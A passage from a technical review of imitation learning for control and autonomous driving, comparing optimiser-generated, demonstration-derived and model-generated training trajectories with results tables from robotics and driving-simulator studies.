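where $\ell$ is the cost of the current step. Suppose that in front of the pillar this sum equals $(u^2-1)^2$ for a steering action $u$. Steering left ($u=-1$) or right ($u=1$) costs nothing, and going straight on ($u=0$) costs 1. Cloning an even mixture of the two labels gives $u=0$. Minimising the sum gives one of the two good actions. A network whose output changes continuously still has a problem if it goes left in some states and right in others, because somewhere in between it has to steer straight ahead.

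The constraints also enter training through the value function. Milios and colleagues use an MPC with soft constraints, so an action that leads to a violation ten steps later already has a high $V$ at the next step. Soft constraints also fill the gap in coverage because the solver returns an answer for states outside the limits, so the data can include recoveries from violations and more examples close to the boundary.

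They prove that a policy that exactly minimises this loss approaches a safe optimal one as the number of training states grows. A policy trained on finite data only roughly minimises the loss, and their guarantee for it concerns stability.

### Twenty thousand trajectories in twelve minutes

A fast solver can generate labels for a simple enough problem in very little time. In *GCIMOPT*, Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026) computed 20,000 optimal trajectories for each of four simulated systems on a laptop, in less than 12 minutes per system. They then enlarged the dataset by relabelling goals, since a trajectory also demonstrates how to reach each state it passes through. Pairing each state of a 35-step trajectory with every later one as its goal gives 630 examples instead of 35.

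Small networks trained on these examples by plain cloning did well. The table shows the results for the widest ones:

| Simulated system | Training examples | Reached the goal | Cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 11.3 million | 94.3% | 29.9% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 14.8 million | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 14.8 million | 97.8% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm | 11.3 million | 98.7% | −0.2% |

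The arm seems to beat the optimum only because it had to come within 2 cm of the goal, while the optimiser had to reach the goal exactly.

Relabelling adds goals but no new states, and the three-dimensional drone's policy suffered from missing states. As the network's error on the data fell during training, its success rate first rose and then dropped sharply. Goikoetxea and Palacián suspect that copying the data more exactly led to aggressive manoeuvres, which could destabilise the drone, and that adding more unsafe states to the data would help. All of this drone's training trajectories started from a hover, because that made the solver converge more reliably. The planar drone's trajectories started at any pitch angle and at speeds of several metres per second, and its policy hardly ever failed. The three-dimensional drone is also harder to fly, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits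 the idea that optimised trajectories include recoveries from mistakes only if some of them start in the states those mistakes lead to.

The study provides little evidence about safety. The optimiser imposed only actuator limits and simple bounds such as joint ranges, with no obstacles to avoid. A run counted as a success if it reached the goal, regardless of what happened on the way.

### Training on the predicted rollout

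The run-time check that Hose and colleagues designed accepts a network's action sequence if it meets every constraint, ends in the terminal set and costs no more than the stored backup plan. A network can copy an MPC with a small average error and still fail this check often. Clement and colleagues therefore train the network on the conditions of the check itself. Their method, Seq-AMPC, uses no expert actions:

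1. The network receives a starting state and chooses one action.
2. The known dynamics give the next state, from which the same network chooses the next action, until the plan covers the whole horizon of 10 or 20 steps.
3. The loss scores the entire predicted rollout, and training adjusts the network by calculating how each action affected that score through the dynamics.

The main loss has four parts:

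$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{limits}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{accept}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{limits}}$ is the square of the worst constraint violation in the rollout, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ penalises rollouts that end outside the terminal set. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{limits}}$ uses the worst violation, one collision counts in full even if the other nineteen steps are safe, although training still averages over starting states. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}$ is the MPC's objective, scaled by the cost of a simple stabilising controller.

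$\mathcal{L}_{\text{accept}}$ imitates the cost comparison in the run-time check. It moves the simulated machine one step ahead, has the network plan again from there, and compares the new plan with the shifted old one, which would be the backup at run time. It penalises the new plan unless its cost is lower by a small margin. Clement and colleagues also apply the first two penalties to the new plan.

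Suppose the policy for the braking car coasts for one step when it should brake at 1 m/s², then brakes fully from then on. This mistake adds about 40 cm to the stopping distance at 20 m/s and about 4 cm at 2 m/s. Squared imitation error is the same in both cases, but a loss on the predicted rollout penalises the mistake at 20 m/s more if it carries the car past the wall.

Clement and colleagues compared training with and without expert actions on four simulated systems, using the same sampled starting states. They also compared their step-by-step network with an ordinary one that outputs the whole plan at once. The table shows the share of test episodes that succeeded without a safety filter:

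| Simulated system | Step by step, no expert actions (Seq-AMPC) | Whole plan, no expert actions | Step by step, imitation | Whole plan, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 96.9% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| Robot arm in a shelf | 91.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% |

Expert actions made almost no difference on the quadcopter and the chain. Imitation scored zero on the arm because every training state there was at rest, so the networks were never trained on plans that began in mid-motion, which they needed from the second step on. Seq-AMPC also trains on plans from the predicted next state, where the arm is already moving. Imitation might have worked if the MPC problem had also been solved from moving states, so the result is better evidence for the importance of coverage than against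 expert labels.

With the filter on, the controller applied 99.1 per cent of the network's proposals on the quadcopter, 98.7 on the chain, 98.3 on the vehicle and 97.2 on the arm. These shares are high largely because Clement and colleagues relaxed the filter's cost test. Close to the target, the proposal and the backup cost almost the same, and the original test rejects a proposal that costs even slightly more. With that test, the filter applied only 35.7 per cent of proposals on the vehicle and 4.4 per cent on the arm. The relaxed test allows a small excess cost, capped at 90 per cent of the cost of the previous step. The total cost of the remaining plan still falls at every step, so the machine converges to its target, and safety does not depend on the cost comparison.

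Without the filter, the learned policies violated a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes. With the filter, no policy violated a constraint in its 3,000 test episodes, and every episode reached its target. But the stored backup plan, followed without any network, also succeeded every time, because it came from an MPC and was already close to optimal. The network was more useful when the first plan was safe but poor. Following such a plan gave an average cost 11 to 71 per cent higher than MPC's, depending on the system, and replanning with the network reduced the excess to between 0.1 and 5.3 per cent.

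Training took 0.2 to 1.7 hours per policy on one graphics card, but the experiment still used an MPC solver. Clement and colleagues sampled 130,000 starting states and used the solver to discard those with no feasible plan. This step computed the actions that training then ignored. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn without these actions as labels, but it didn't avoid the computation needed to produce them. The solver also provided the first backup plan in every test episode. A different safe plan would also have worked, and an engineer might find a way to choose the starting states with less computation.

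The method needs the dynamics both to train the network and to check its plans, and in the tests the simulated machines followed the same equations. Clement and colleagues added noise to the robot arm's measurements. The unfiltered network kept its success rate of 91.3 per cent with errors of up to 10 milliradians in the joint angles and 10 milliradians per second in their speeds, while MPC's success rate fell by 49 percentage points at a tenth of that noise. A learned policy can be more robust to noise than the optimiser it replaces, but the filter's guarantee doesn't cover noisy measurements.

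### One demonstration, a thousand variations

A cost function for scrubbing a pan is much harder to write than one for stopping a car. For tasks like scrubbing, a person can demonstrate the part that is hard to specify and leave the rest to an optimiser.

*MoMaGen* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) starts from a single demonstration of one to three minutes, in which a person remotely controls a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. It then moves the objects and generates a demonstration for the new scene. Where the robot touches an object, the hand repeats the person's movement relative to that object. An optimiser and a motion planner compute the rest, such as where the base should stand and how the arms reach the object. The robot must be able to reach the object, avoid collisions and keep the object in its camera's view while handling it. Keeping the object in view on the way there is preferred but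 not required.

The visibility constraints are needed because the policy learns from images. The planner has the exact position of every object, so without these constraints it could produce a successful demonstration with the camera pointing away from the objects, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. On a table-tidying task, a policy trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations succeeded in 40 per cent of tests. Removing either or both visibility constraints reduced the success rate to 5 per cent at most.

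Many attempts to generate a demonstration fail:

| Simulated task | Objects moved slightly | Objects anywhere on the furniture | Obstacles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 86% | 60% | 47% |
| Tidy a table | 80% | 64% | 22% |
| Put dishes away | 38% | 34% | 7% |
| Clean a frying pan | 51% | 20% | 16% |

Earlier methods that replay the recorded base movement did about as well in the first column but failed completely in the other two. At a success rate of 7 per cent, generating 1,000 demonstrations takes about 14,000 attempts, and the successful attempts probably come mostly from the easier scenes.

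The resulting policies were still far from reliable. One type of policy picked up a cup in 75 per cent of tests when the cup had moved slightly and in 25 per cent when it could be anywhere on the table. On a real robot, a large pretrained policy trained on 40 real demonstrations never succeeded at the task. Training it on 1,000 generated demonstrations first raised its success rate to 60 per cent, and raised a smaller policy's rate from zero to 10 per cent.

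Lin, Ragunath and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Preserving Data Generation for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, also vary the shape of the objects. A person marks a few keypoints on the gripper or the object it holds, such as the stem of a wine glass. Their method, CP-Gen, records how these points moved relative to the other object in the demonstration and stretches that path along with the object. If a glass becomes one and a half times as tall, a target 10 cm above its base moves to 15 cm. For each time step, an optimiser then looks for joint angles $q$ that put the keypoints in the right place:

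$$q_t = \arg\min_q\ \sum_i \lVert p_i(q) - \hat p_i(t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert q - q_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Here $p_i(q)$ is the position of keypoint $i$, $\hat p_i(t)$ is its target, and the last term keeps the motion smooth. The "constraint" in the method's name is this relation between the keypoints and the object, which describes how to do the task. Collision avoidance applies only to the movements between such steps, which a motion planner computes.

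On eight simulated tasks with objects in new positions, policies trained on CP-Gen's data succeeded in 85 per cent of tests, compared with 63 per cent for MimicGen, an earlier method that used ten human demonstrations where CP-Gen used one. When the objects also had new shapes, the success rates were 70 and 37 per cent. On four real tasks, policies trained only in simulation averaged 83 per cent success with CP-Gen and 40 per cent with MimicGen.

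With the same number of demonstrations, training on a wider variety of shapes raised success on new shapes from 45 to 73 per cent but lowered it on the original shapes from 88 to 72 per cent.

In both methods, a person still supplies the demonstration, divides it into parts and identifies the object that matters in each. Lin and colleagues also mark the keypoints by hand and build the simulation and the program that detects success. Li and colleagues mark when contact begins and ends, and their planner requires full knowledge of the scene. Neither method is designed to demonstrate recoveries. If a grasp fails, MoMaGen abandons the attempt, so its data contain no example of picking up a dropped plate.

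### When an optimiser is enough

An optimiser can replace expert actions completely when the dynamics are known, the state is measured, and an engineer can specify the goal and everything that is forbidden. Seq-AMPC's quadcopter and vehicle meet these conditions. Only part of the pan task can be specified, so a demonstration has to supply the rest. In the kitchen robot example, the optimiser may do all the movements well and still break plates if nobody included a constraint against it.

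The engineer also has to choose starting states that account for the learner's mistakes, since a policy will reach moving, tilted and badly placed states that no optimal trajectory passes through. Before the optimiser generates any data, the engineer has to add a margin to the constraints for copying errors. A run-time check is still necessary, as the racing policy cloned from a filtered expert showed.

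An accurate dynamics model is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. If the model assumes a dry road, every optimised trajectory may brake too late for a wet one, and generating more trajectories doesn't correct the error. Recordings of people driving on the wet road would show them braking earlier.

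## Model-generated trajectories in place of expert data

A recording of a person driving down a street without crashing is evidence that the trajectory was safe there. A model-generated trajectory lacks this evidence, so its safety has to be established another way before a policy copies it. The generator can be the policy itself, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, or a learned world model. Driving allows clear comparisons because researchers can now let camera-based policies drive through reconstructions of real streets.

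### Copying the policy's own rollouts

Closed-loop fine-tuning lets a cloned policy drive in a simulator and then trains it further on the states it reached. Much of this work uses AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim renders new camera images from wherever the policy has taken the car, so the policy's input reflects its own earlier actions. In the studies described here, other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the policy's car.

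DAgger would ask an expert to label each of these states, which is impractical for thousands of simulated drives. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, use the original human recording instead. At each decision, their policy samples 64 possible trajectories, and the car follows the one closest to the path $s^E$ that the human took next:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, \{a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(64)}\}} d\left(a,\ s^E_{t:T}\right)$$

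If even the closest trajectory is more than 3 m from the human's path on average over two seconds, the method gradually blends it into that path. The policy then learns to reproduce the resulting trajectories. The algorithm has no separate collision check, so closeness to the human's path is the only evidence that they are safe.

*Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) used an earlier version of the idea and reduced collisions by 25.7 per cent on a planning task. The method required deterministic dynamics and a policy that chooses from a limited set of distinct actions, so it does not work with many camera-based policies.

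RoaD's policy had already learned from 20,000 hours of human driving. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 137 hours of its own rollouts and tested it in 920 unfamiliar scenes:

| Further training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Distance between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 28.3% | 0.44 km |
| More human recordings | 6.3% | 27.8% | 0.42 km |
| Human trajectories rendered in AlpaSim | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.50 km |
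| Own rollouts, no guidance | 5.8% | 25.4% | 0.48 km |
| Closest samples, no blending | 5.2% | 24.9% | 0.50 km |
| Full method | 2.4% | 21.0% | 0.63 km |
| Full method, second round | 4.2% | 19.7% | 0.66 km |

The collision figures include near misses. The off-road figures are high partly because the test treats everything outside the lane markings as off-road.

Copying its own unguided rollouts did not make the policy collide less. This is roughly what the mathematics predicts, because for actions sampled from the current policy

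$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right] = 0$$

Training on all of a policy's own samples does not, on average, push it in any particular direction. Selecting among them can add information, but this policy's samples were often so similar that none was close to the human driver's path. Collisions fell by more than half only when the method could also blend that path into the labels, so the improvement still depended on a human driver.

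The second round shows why an overall score is not enough. The car drove further between incidents and left the road less often, but its collision rate rose from 2.4 to 4.2 per cent. Longer drives explain little of the increase, since collisions per kilometre also rose, from about 0.16 to 0.27, though they remained below the original policy's 0.35.

### Checking a correction by simulation

A human path is a poor guide once the car is far from it. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rule-based expert with access to the lanes and the positions of other vehicles in the CARLA simulator. This expert normally responds to a predicted collision by braking fully along its planned path. When Zhong and colleagues simulated its advice in states that had led to crashes, the car still crashed fairly often. The expert completes 92 per cent of test routes, but it can give bad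 advice in states it would not have reached itself.

Their method tests the advice before the policy copies it:

1. If the expert predicts a collision, the method shifts its path sideways in small steps. At junctions, it also tries a quarter and a half of the current speed as alternatives to stopping.
2. It simulates each combination with the car's own steering and braking logic, assuming that other road users keep their current controls.
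3. It keeps the combinations that hit nothing and stay in permitted lanes. Of these, it prefers the fastest and then the least shifted.
4. If none passes, the label is full braking along the original path.

The last label has no safety certificate, but it is sensible because braking makes a crash less severe when the car can no longer avoid it.

The method also uses simulated rollouts to decide when the expert takes over, which happens when braking would no longer prevent the collision but another manoeuvre would. In a separate run, the policy drives until it commits an infraction, and the method labels the states leading up to the infraction.

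Zhong and colleagues applied this to SimLingo, a camera-based policy for which collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of failed routes. They added about 51,000 examples to its training data. SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent on one benchmark, and from 55 to 63 per cent on another with unfamiliar situations. A baseline with the ordinary expert and simpler takeover rules reached 67.4 and 58.3 per cent. The clearest safety result was a 45 per cent fall in near-collisions (moments when the car was at most 0.1 seconds from impact) as a share of all moments within two seconds of impact.

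The improved expert explains only part of the gain, because good corrections help little if the training data rarely include the states that need them. When Zhong and colleagues gave the baseline their improved expert but kept the baseline's takeover rules, its driving score did not improve. Without takeovers based on simulated rollouts, the full method's success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points without the extra paths and speeds.

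### Discarding what follows an infraction

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that can keep a car in its lane and follow the vehicle ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They froze its vision network and trained 5 per cent of its parameters on rollouts. Over five rounds, they kept only the states before each rollout's first infraction, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the road.

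States that pass this filter can still be unsafe. The car 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s has not yet committed an infraction, but it can no longer stop. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test in *Learning from Mistakes*. They keep only mistakes that the car could still correct and look for a feasible correction to each.

In most of these states, Gao and colleagues use a program with access to the map to draw a target curve that brings the car back to its route within two to three seconds. They do not use the policy's own behaviour as a target. The program gives no target if the manoeuvre would be too sharp, or if the car would pass an obstacle more closely than the human driver did. Some rounds use no target trajectories, only a penalty for plans that pass within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user.

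Both kinds of supervision teach the policy to steer but not to brake. The program never sets a slower speed than the policy had planned, and the penalty can bend a path but not shorten it. The number of failures in 433 test scenes reflects this:

| Policy | Left road or route | At-fault front collision | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| Trained on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
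| Also trained on corrected rollouts | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| The same, without the rule for following vehicles | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Training on rollouts eliminated most of the steering failures but none of the front collisions. A hand-written rule prevents many more collisions by limiting the car's speed based on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human driver's timing was known, the final policy was earlier than the human driver. The program's preference for keeping up speed may contribute to this, but Gao and colleagues did not test that separately. They used these 433 scenes to develop the method, so the totals may be optimistic.

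### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

A program that has learned to drive by trial and error can replace the human as teacher. Learning this way takes millions of attempts, which is too slow if a simulator has to render camera images for each one. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl et al., 2026) therefore trains the teacher in a simulator without images, where it receives the map and the positions of other road users directly. The teacher is rewarded for progress along the route and penalized for collisions and for leaving the road. Episodes continue after these failures, so the teacher also learns to recover.

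The camera-based student then drives in AlpaSim. At each state the student reaches, the algorithm starts the teacher from the same state in the teacher's own simulator and uses the path the teacher drives as the label. In a separate experiment without cameras, a student needed 6,800 simulated drives to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, while continued reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

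Da Col and colleagues tested two camera-based policies, TransFuser and VaVAM, in 441 unfamiliar scenes. Their comparison with RoaD uses only its blending step, because these policies produce a single plan and offer no samples to choose from. The distances count both collisions and off-road events:

| Further training | At-fault collisions, TransFuser | At-fault collisions, VaVAM | Distance per infraction, TransFuser | Distance per infraction, VaVAM |
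|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 18.6% | 0.23 km | 0.08 km |
| Human trajectories | 26.0% | 12.8% | 0.24 km | 0.18 km |
| Blending towards the human's path | 17.1% | 11.0% | 0.42 km | 0.22 km |
| OPTED | 23.4% | 13.5% | 0.43 km | 0.25 km |

OPTED had the highest overall score for both policies, but blending towards the human's path led to fewer collisions. TransFuser's collision rate more than doubled with OPTED. Da Col and colleagues explain that the car drives further before something goes wrong, and the distance between collisions is about the same as before. If so, the teacher kept TransFuser on the road but did not make it better at avoiding other vehicles.

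No one checks the teacher's individual labels. The only assurance that they are safe is the reward the teacher was trained on, which penalizes collisions but does not forbid them. Da Col and colleagues found that following the teacher's labels in AlpaSim led to an infraction every 0.78 km. The teacher drove 1.75 km per infraction when it used its own controls, so converting its actions into a path accounted for some of the infractions.

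A safer teacher does not always produce a safer student. In the experiment without cameras, one alternative teacher drove 3.74 km per infraction, compared with 3.17 km for the chosen teacher, but its student drove only 2.08 km per infraction, compared with 2.86 km for the chosen teacher's student. Da Col and colleagues attribute this partly to the alternative teacher's memory, since its actions depended on earlier events while the student received only the current state.

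*DriveZero* (He, Hu et al., 2026) also trained a teacher without images, using about 920,000 recorded scenes as starting points. The teacher loses 1 point for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, and either ends the drive. It gains half a point for reaching the goal. At each step, it can also gain a small reward, calculated by multiplying six scores for qualities such as comfort and distance from other vehicles, so a zero on any of them reduces that reward to zero. In closed-loop tests on recorded scenes, the teacher's collision score was between 97.4 and 98.9 out of 100.

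Unlike OPTED's student, DriveZero's camera-based student policy never drives during training. It learns from images recorded during human driving, paired with the trajectories the teacher would drive from the same positions. The main data therefore show what the teacher would do in situations that human drivers reached, but not how to recover from the student's own mistakes.

The teacher's trajectories did not automatically improve on the human ones. The comparison used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans in recorded scenes:

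| Training trajectories | No-collision score | Staying on the road | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.76 | 98.95 | 93.92 |
| Teacher | 98.60 | 98.81 | 93.61 |
| Teacher, with additional goals | 99.17 | 99.14 | 94.41 |

The advantage came from having the teacher drive to several destinations from the same scene, which a single human recording cannot show. The differences in safety are small, and NAVSIM does not expose the policy to the consequences of its actions over a whole drive. For the camera policy's fully closed-loop test, *DriveZero* reports route completion and a combined score but no separate collision rate.

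A harder NAVSIM test moves the car to states away from the human driver's path. In those states, adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the training data raised the no-collision score from 90.5 to 94.6 and the score for staying on the road from 89.2 to 95.6. The added scenes barely changed either score in the test's ordinary scenes.

### Experience inside a world model

In AlpaSim, a recorded car can rear-end the policy's car if the policy brakes earlier than the human did. A world model can instead predict how other road users would respond. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports fewer of these "ghost" collisions when planners drive in its learned world model than when traffic repeats a recording. The paper also trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, where crashes do no damage. On NAVSIM, this policy collided less than policies trained only on fixed expert data.

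These imagined drives depend on the world model for both the response of traffic and the images that follow. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) adds a program outside the world model that checks each road user's predicted movement at every update for collisions, crossed barriers and other errors. If a movement fails, a conventional planner proposes a replacement, which has to pass the same checks. This prevents one simulated car from driving through another, but it does not show that real drivers would behave the same way. A model in which oncoming cars always give way could pass every check and still teach a policy to turn in front of them.

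Robotics experiments can measure a safety constraint more directly. Nakamura and colleagues trained a safety policy inside a world model, and it prevented most spills from a familiar type of bag of sweets, but not from stiffer bags. Counting only successful grasps would have shown neither result.

### When a model checks its own data

The main objection to generated data is that checking it with the model that produced it can miss that model's errors. Suppose a world model trained only on dry roads predicts that braking slows a car at 5 m/s², when a wet road allows only 4. It generates thousands of drives in which a car at 20 m/s starts braking 40 m from a wall and stops in time. If the same model checks these drives, they all pass. A policy that copies them also passes a final test inside the model, but on a real wet road it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

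The experiments support the objection when nothing external corrects the data. RoaD's unguided rollouts did not reduce collisions. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they trained a policy without target trajectories. Adding states from the policy's own rollouts raised its average score by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of that gain disappeared when they turned off the penalty for driving too close to obstacles.

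Mixing in real data can keep a policy from losing what it had learned, but it does not identify the bad examples. Suppose half the examples come from people who start braking 50 m from the wall on the wet road, and half come from the model, which starts at 40 m. A policy that averages them brakes at half strength between 50 m and 40 m and still hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

The evidence on mixing expert data with model-generated trajectories is indirect. When Garcia-Cobo and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps instead of 4,200, collisions rose from 2.4 to 4.2 per cent, and they suspect that the lack of original training data contributed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, human recordings helped when the method altered them to show the car slightly out of position, but directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the average score by 0.07. A recording shows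 what the human did from one position at one moment, and the same action may be wrong for a car that reaches a different position two seconds earlier.

Filtering with a simulator has stronger support, especially from RoG-DAgger, but the simulator has its own errors. Zhong and colleagues' rollouts assume that other drivers keep their current controls. In drives that ended in a collision, their takeover rule first triggered within the last two seconds in 65 per cent of cases. This was better than the best alternative, at 50 per cent, but the rule still missed this window in about a third of the crashes.

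Testing in the simulator used for training can also overstate the final improvement. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested RoaD in 75 scenes, using both the renderer that had produced its training images and a different one. The distance between incidents rose from 0.28 to 0.75 km with the training renderer and from 0.33 to 0.58 km with the other. Results varied a lot between runs, but the improvement seems to transfer only partly. The test also changed only the images, and the replayed traffic still did not react.

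The collision rates in these driving studies all come from simulation. *DriveZero* reports a demonstration of its teacher on real streets, but no collision rate. Simulated safety figures also need to be read alongside progress. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), safety improved but progress fell from 54 to 48 per cent, and close encounters rose slightly when those that were not the car's fault were included. When Gao and colleagues tested their policy on another benchmark, its no-collision score was lower than that of the original openpilot (0.77 compared with 0.82), largely because the original often stopped before it could collide with anything.

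An outside check is therefore the best of the replies, provided it uses information the generator lacks. A second simulator that also assumed dry roads would rate the same late braking as safe, but testing the brakes once on a wet road would reveal the error.

### Which parts of expert data they replace

Generated trajectories are better at covering states than at supplying the other three things that expert data provide. A policy's own rollouts show where its mistakes lead, which human recordings rarely do. Rollouts can replace further human driving for this purpose, but every camera-based driving policy covered here that was fine-tuned on its own rollouts had already learned from an expert. The reinforcement-learning teachers started without an expert, but they received maps and exact positions instead of camera images.

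Model-generated trajectories can also teach recovery if something supplies a good correction. The evidence is strong for steering back onto the road and weaker for avoiding other vehicles. RoaD and RoG-DAgger reduced collisions or near-collisions, but OPTED's results were mixed, and Gao and colleagues used the original software and a rule to control braking.

Model-generated trajectories still depend on a goal from outside the model. In RoaD the goal comes from the human's path, and for the reinforcement-learning teachers it comes from recorded destinations and a reward that an engineer wrote. A teacher can drive to new destinations, as in *DriveZero*, but someone still has to define good driving.

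Generated trajectories do not show what is forbidden either. *DriveZero*'s reward contains no penalty for running a red light. Its camera policy still scored above 98 for obeying traffic lights on NAVSIM, but NAVSIM evaluates short plans in recorded traffic. The AlpaSim scoring that Gao and colleagues used does not include traffic lights, so a policy could run a red light without losing points if it did not hit anything.
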